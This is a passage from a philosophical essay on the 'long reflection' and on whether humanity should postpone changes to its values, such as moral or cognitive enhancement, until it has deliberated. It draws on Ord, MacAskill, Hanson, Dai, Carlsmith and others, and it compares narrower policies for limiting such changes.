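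Recovery from addiction can give a person reason to make a change permanent. Suppose a man who has stopped drinking has a 2 per cent chance of starting again each time he seriously reconsiders. If he reconsiders every week, he has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through a year without drinking. If he reconsiders four times a year, the chance is about 92 per cent. It therefore makes sense for him to treat the matter as closed most weeks.

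A man who has decided to give up drinking doesn't have to make it impossible to reconsider. He could agree to discuss the decision only in the morning, with a friend who has also given up drinking. Like a smoker who deletes an unwanted craving, he would lose very little if a treatment permanently removed his craving for alcohol. He would still remember what drinking was like, and could decide to have a glass of champagne at his daughter's wedding.

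## Should such changes wait for a long collective deliberation?

A man who has given up drinking can talk the decision over with a friend who hasn't made the same change. But if nearly everyone had changed their values, there might be nobody unchanged left to ask. Some philosophers therefore think humanity should work out what it values before making changes on that scale, even if this takes thousands of years.

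Toby Ord and William MacAskill call this period the long reflection. Ord described it in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) quotes the main passages. Ord thinks humanity should first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. In his view, people should then take their time to reflect on what they want, and only afterwards take bold steps that could permanently determine the future. His examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt "a stunning diversity of new biological forms".

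Ord suggested that the long reflection might take centuries or more. In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collects in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. He compares this to thinking before choosing a career. If our descendants could survive for a billion years, 10,000 years would be the equivalent of about seven hours in an 80-year life. He also thinks we are probably making terrible moral mistakes without knowing it, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery, despite being brilliant and caring deeply about ethics.

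### Changing the people who deliberate

A change of values seems an obvious thing to postpone, because it would change the people doing the reflecting. Afterwards, they might see nothing wrong with a bad change, whereas people who settled another planet and ruined it could still see that they had ruined it.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people will vote next year on a treatment that makes people more content, and 400 are in favour. If 300 people picked at random take the treatment before the vote and all come to approve of it, they will join about 280 supporters among the other 700, and the treatment will win by about 580 votes to 420. The 300 know what the treatment is like and the others don't, but the treatment itself may have caused their approval. The town therefore can't tell whether the trial gave voters better information or just created enough supporters to decide the result.

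Leaving everyone as they are may not work either, because people may not be clever or kind enough to find a good answer, however long they think. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda allows for this by describing a long reflection "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". MacAskill says that higher IQs and more empathy would be good on almost any moral view, as long as everything else stayed the same. But more empathy would probably change other things too. A man who starts to feel strangers' pain may come to care about them for their own sake, which is a change in his values.

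Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that whether to enhance ourselves must be one of the main questions for the long reflection. If people had to enhance themselves before they could reflect well, they would have answered that question before properly considering it.

Ord suggests a partial solution in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. He would develop narrow, safe tools to help people think, such as Wikipedia and programs that prove theorems. These tools can correct people's reasoning without directly changing what they want, but they don't help much if people don't care enough about the answer.

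### Different routes to different values

Some philosophers think that what is valuable for a person is whatever an ideal version of her would value. This ideal self might know all the facts, imagine them vividly and reason without bias. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher drawn to this view, examined its problems in 2021. People have conflicting wants, and different ways of improving their knowledge and reasoning might resolve those conflicts differently.

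One of his examples is a novel that turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He may go on thinking that it brainwashes people unless he reads it, in which case he will think it opened his eyes. So before he can ask what his ideal self would want, he has to decide whether his ideal self has read the novel.

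Carlsmith adds that the order of someone's experiences could affect the values they end up with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman gives 50 per cent of her concern to other people. Reading a certain novel would halve that share, whatever it is at the time, and a year of nursing would add 30 percentage points. If she reads the novel first, her share goes from 50 to 25 to 55, and she ends up putting other people first. If she works as a nurse first, it goes from 50 to 80 to 40, and she ends up putting herself first. She will probably approve of the result in either case.

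Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain why to a human, except to say that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith is more drawn to a world of happy puppies, but the giant mind tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has understood something he hasn't or has simply become an alien.

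Someone deciding how to improve his values could ask which method his improved self would choose, but if he had been through brainwashing, he might choose brainwashing. Carlsmith compares relying on the improved self's choice to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to use the best one.

Different routes might still lead to similar values. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and says he would be more doubtful that one exists if they didn't. Even without convergence, Carlsmith thinks his possible ideal selves might agree on what to avoid. Few of them, for example, would want to eat as many bricks as possible. But he concludes that none of them has final authority over him and that he has to choose which to listen to. If he is right, a long reflection could rule out many mistakes but still leave several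 acceptable futures, and which one people preferred might depend on the order in which they had enhanced themselves.

### More time or better people

Dai thinks the name "long reflection" wrongly suggests that people mainly need more time to think. He prefers "long self-correction" because he believes people are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies safely. In his view, they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise it. He also thinks that flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments easily mislead them, and that much of their morality is a competition for status that discourages careful thought. He chose these flaws because they seem hard to fix, even with greater intelligence.

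He doesn't propose a treatment for them. He is hopeful because people seem to have made moral progress over a very long time, for reasons he finds mysterious. He wants to preserve the conditions in which this progress happened and to prevent anyone from gaining the power to end it permanently.

Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing and would endorse both. He thinks Dai's list identifies abilities people would need to improve during a long reflection. He also sees the reflection as a continuation of the messy progress people have made over some three thousand years through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. He is wary of giving it a formal structure, which could make it more likely to get stuck.

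They still disagree about what should come first. Ord would deal with urgent dangers before settling down to think, just as people put out a fire before discussing how to rebuild. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until the correction is mostly finished, because flawed people might drift towards bad values or stop too early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That is plausible for a political movement that takes decades to spread, but less so for a treatment that millions of people could take within a year, especially if it left them unable to see the trap.

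Dai's proposal also requires people to agree on what counts as a flaw. He includes the desire for power and status, but someone who stopped caring about status would have changed her values as well as her abilities. One reader objected that status and power are what motivate most people to do anything at all. If people gave up this desire gradually, those who still cared about status could point out what the others had lost.

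### Holding back change for centuries

Hanson thinks the long reflection would be close to impossible. People's small choices often move in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, a world government would need far more control over people's lives than it would to prevent nuclear war.

People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. For example, if 200 countries all had to agree and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would be only about 13 per cent.

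Ord answers that Hanson is attacking a straw man. He and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligent AI or spreading across the galaxy, and have not proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. People could take a radical step once they were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer way to do it. In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord also guesses that minimal binding international rules would work better than a single world state. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

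This answer works well for space travel, since a rocket launch is hard to hide. But changes of values may be more like the small choices Hanson describes. A lawyer who wants a partnership, a couple who want to argue less and a teenager who wants to fit in could each go to a clinic privately. None of them would endanger humanity's future, but millions of people like them might change what most people want. An authority could stop them only by watching clinics everywhere.

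A delay would also affect the values of the people who lived through it. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that without economic growth, people could get ahead only by making others worse off, and would use moral arguments to do it. Engineering and business also reward clear thinking, so people might reason less well if there were less of both. Ord's version of the long reflection doesn't require growth to stop, and Larks accepts that growth may be allowed. But even a prosperous delay might change people's values. Lukas Gloor notes in a comment that many altruists form their values in response to urgent problems, so people who grew up without such problems might come to care about different things.

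### If safety itself requires enhancement

The plan also assumes that people can make the world safe before they reflect. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* reports the objection that removing nearly all existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions, including decisions about cognitive enhancement. If Persson and Savulescu are right that the world won't be safe without moral enhancement, people would have to change their values before they could safely discuss whether to change them.

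Keeping the reflection going might require another enhancement, longer lives. Stocker points out that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, and asks why so many people would make sacrifices for a result they would never see. He suggests that they might if they lived much longer, but whether to extend lives is itself a question for the reflection. Longer lives could also slow moral progress. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, mentions Max Planck's idea that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and suggests that morality may advance in the same way.

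Ord admits that "first eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification. Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), doubts that reflection has to be a distinct phase. It might continue indefinitely, with people taking on new questions as they arise. That makes the objection less serious, because people could accept one well-tested enhancement to make the world safer and go on debating the others. But that enhancement might influence how they judged the next one.

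### People who can't wait

A delay of centuries amounts to a refusal for someone who will die before it ends. Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who objected to turning living people into caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, so that others can one day dance on the floor above. A woman with lifelong depression might object in the same way if someone asked her to wait until philosophers had agreed on the value of happiness.

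MacAskill suggests solving poverty and other especially bad problems before the long reflection. Ord would postpone only radical changes, so the patient's doctors could keep treating her with ordinary methods. These replies answer her complaint unless the only effective treatment would also permanently change her values.

*For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the idea, proposes a much shorter wait. It predicts that people working with AI may eventually make more progress in a few years than they could make alone in a thousand. A wait of a few years would be easier to justify than one of centuries, since patients already wait years for new drugs to pass their trials. But a reader objects that any step of reasoning can be wrong, so people need to keep checking their conclusions against experience. Here they would need the experience of people who have changed their values, so even a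 short reflection would need volunteers to change theirs. People who are suffering now have the best reason to volunteer.

### Narrower rules

One alternative to a general delay is to allow reversible changes and postpone irreversible ones. Patients could go on using adjustable brain stimulators, and other people could learn from their experience, but nobody could yet make himself permanently certain of a religion. Regulators would have to check all five conditions for reconsidering, not just whether a clinic could reverse the procedure. They would also have to limit the rule to new technologies, since having a child can change a parent's values irreversibly too.

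Another possibility is to restrict only people who hold lasting power, whose changes to themselves worry MacAskill most. In *What We Owe the Future*, which Larks quotes, he says that lying and brainwashing should be "especially off limits for people in positions of power". Restricting only this group would leave the depressed woman free to choose and give the authorities far fewer people to watch.

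But powerful people are the hardest to restrain, and a politician could change his values the year before he took office. A ruler could also change everyone else's values instead of his own. MacAskill imagines a dictator who doesn't need to watch his citizens because he has had them designed to support him. The rule would have to cover changes rulers make to other people's minds as well as their own.

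The three policies would treat some typical cases differently:

| Case | Delay every change | Postpone irreversible changes | Restrict lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient tries an adjustable stimulator | Waits | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| A private citizen has a permanent treatment | Waits | Waits | Goes ahead |
| A ruler for life has a reversible treatment | Waits | Goes ahead | Forbidden |
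| Half a country has a reversible treatment | Waits | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The two narrower rules would work better together. Private citizens could make reversible changes, permanent changes would normally wait, and people with lasting power would face the strictest limits. There could be exceptions for patients with no other hope of relief. But neither rule limits how many people change at once, so half a country could do so. Another reader of Dai's post argues that people can learn by trial and error as long as their errors are small and slow enough to correct. That is a reason to limit how many people can take a new treatment at first.

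Any of these policies would fail if only careful people followed it. In an article that MichaelA quotes, Gloor similarly argues that if we leave moral questions to our descendants, those who are thoughtful and willing to change course will probably avoid the worst futures anyway, and that the greater danger is such people losing control. A voluntary delay would also put those who observed it at a disadvantage, as it would Maya if she waited and Tom took the treatment. So even a narrow rule needs some enforcement, though much less than delaying every change would.

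If the town in the example limited its trial to 300 people, it could count their votes separately from those of the other 700. If most people in both groups were in favour, the treatment would not have produced the majority among the 700. If only the treated group was in favour, the town could wait, and most of its people would still have the values they started with.
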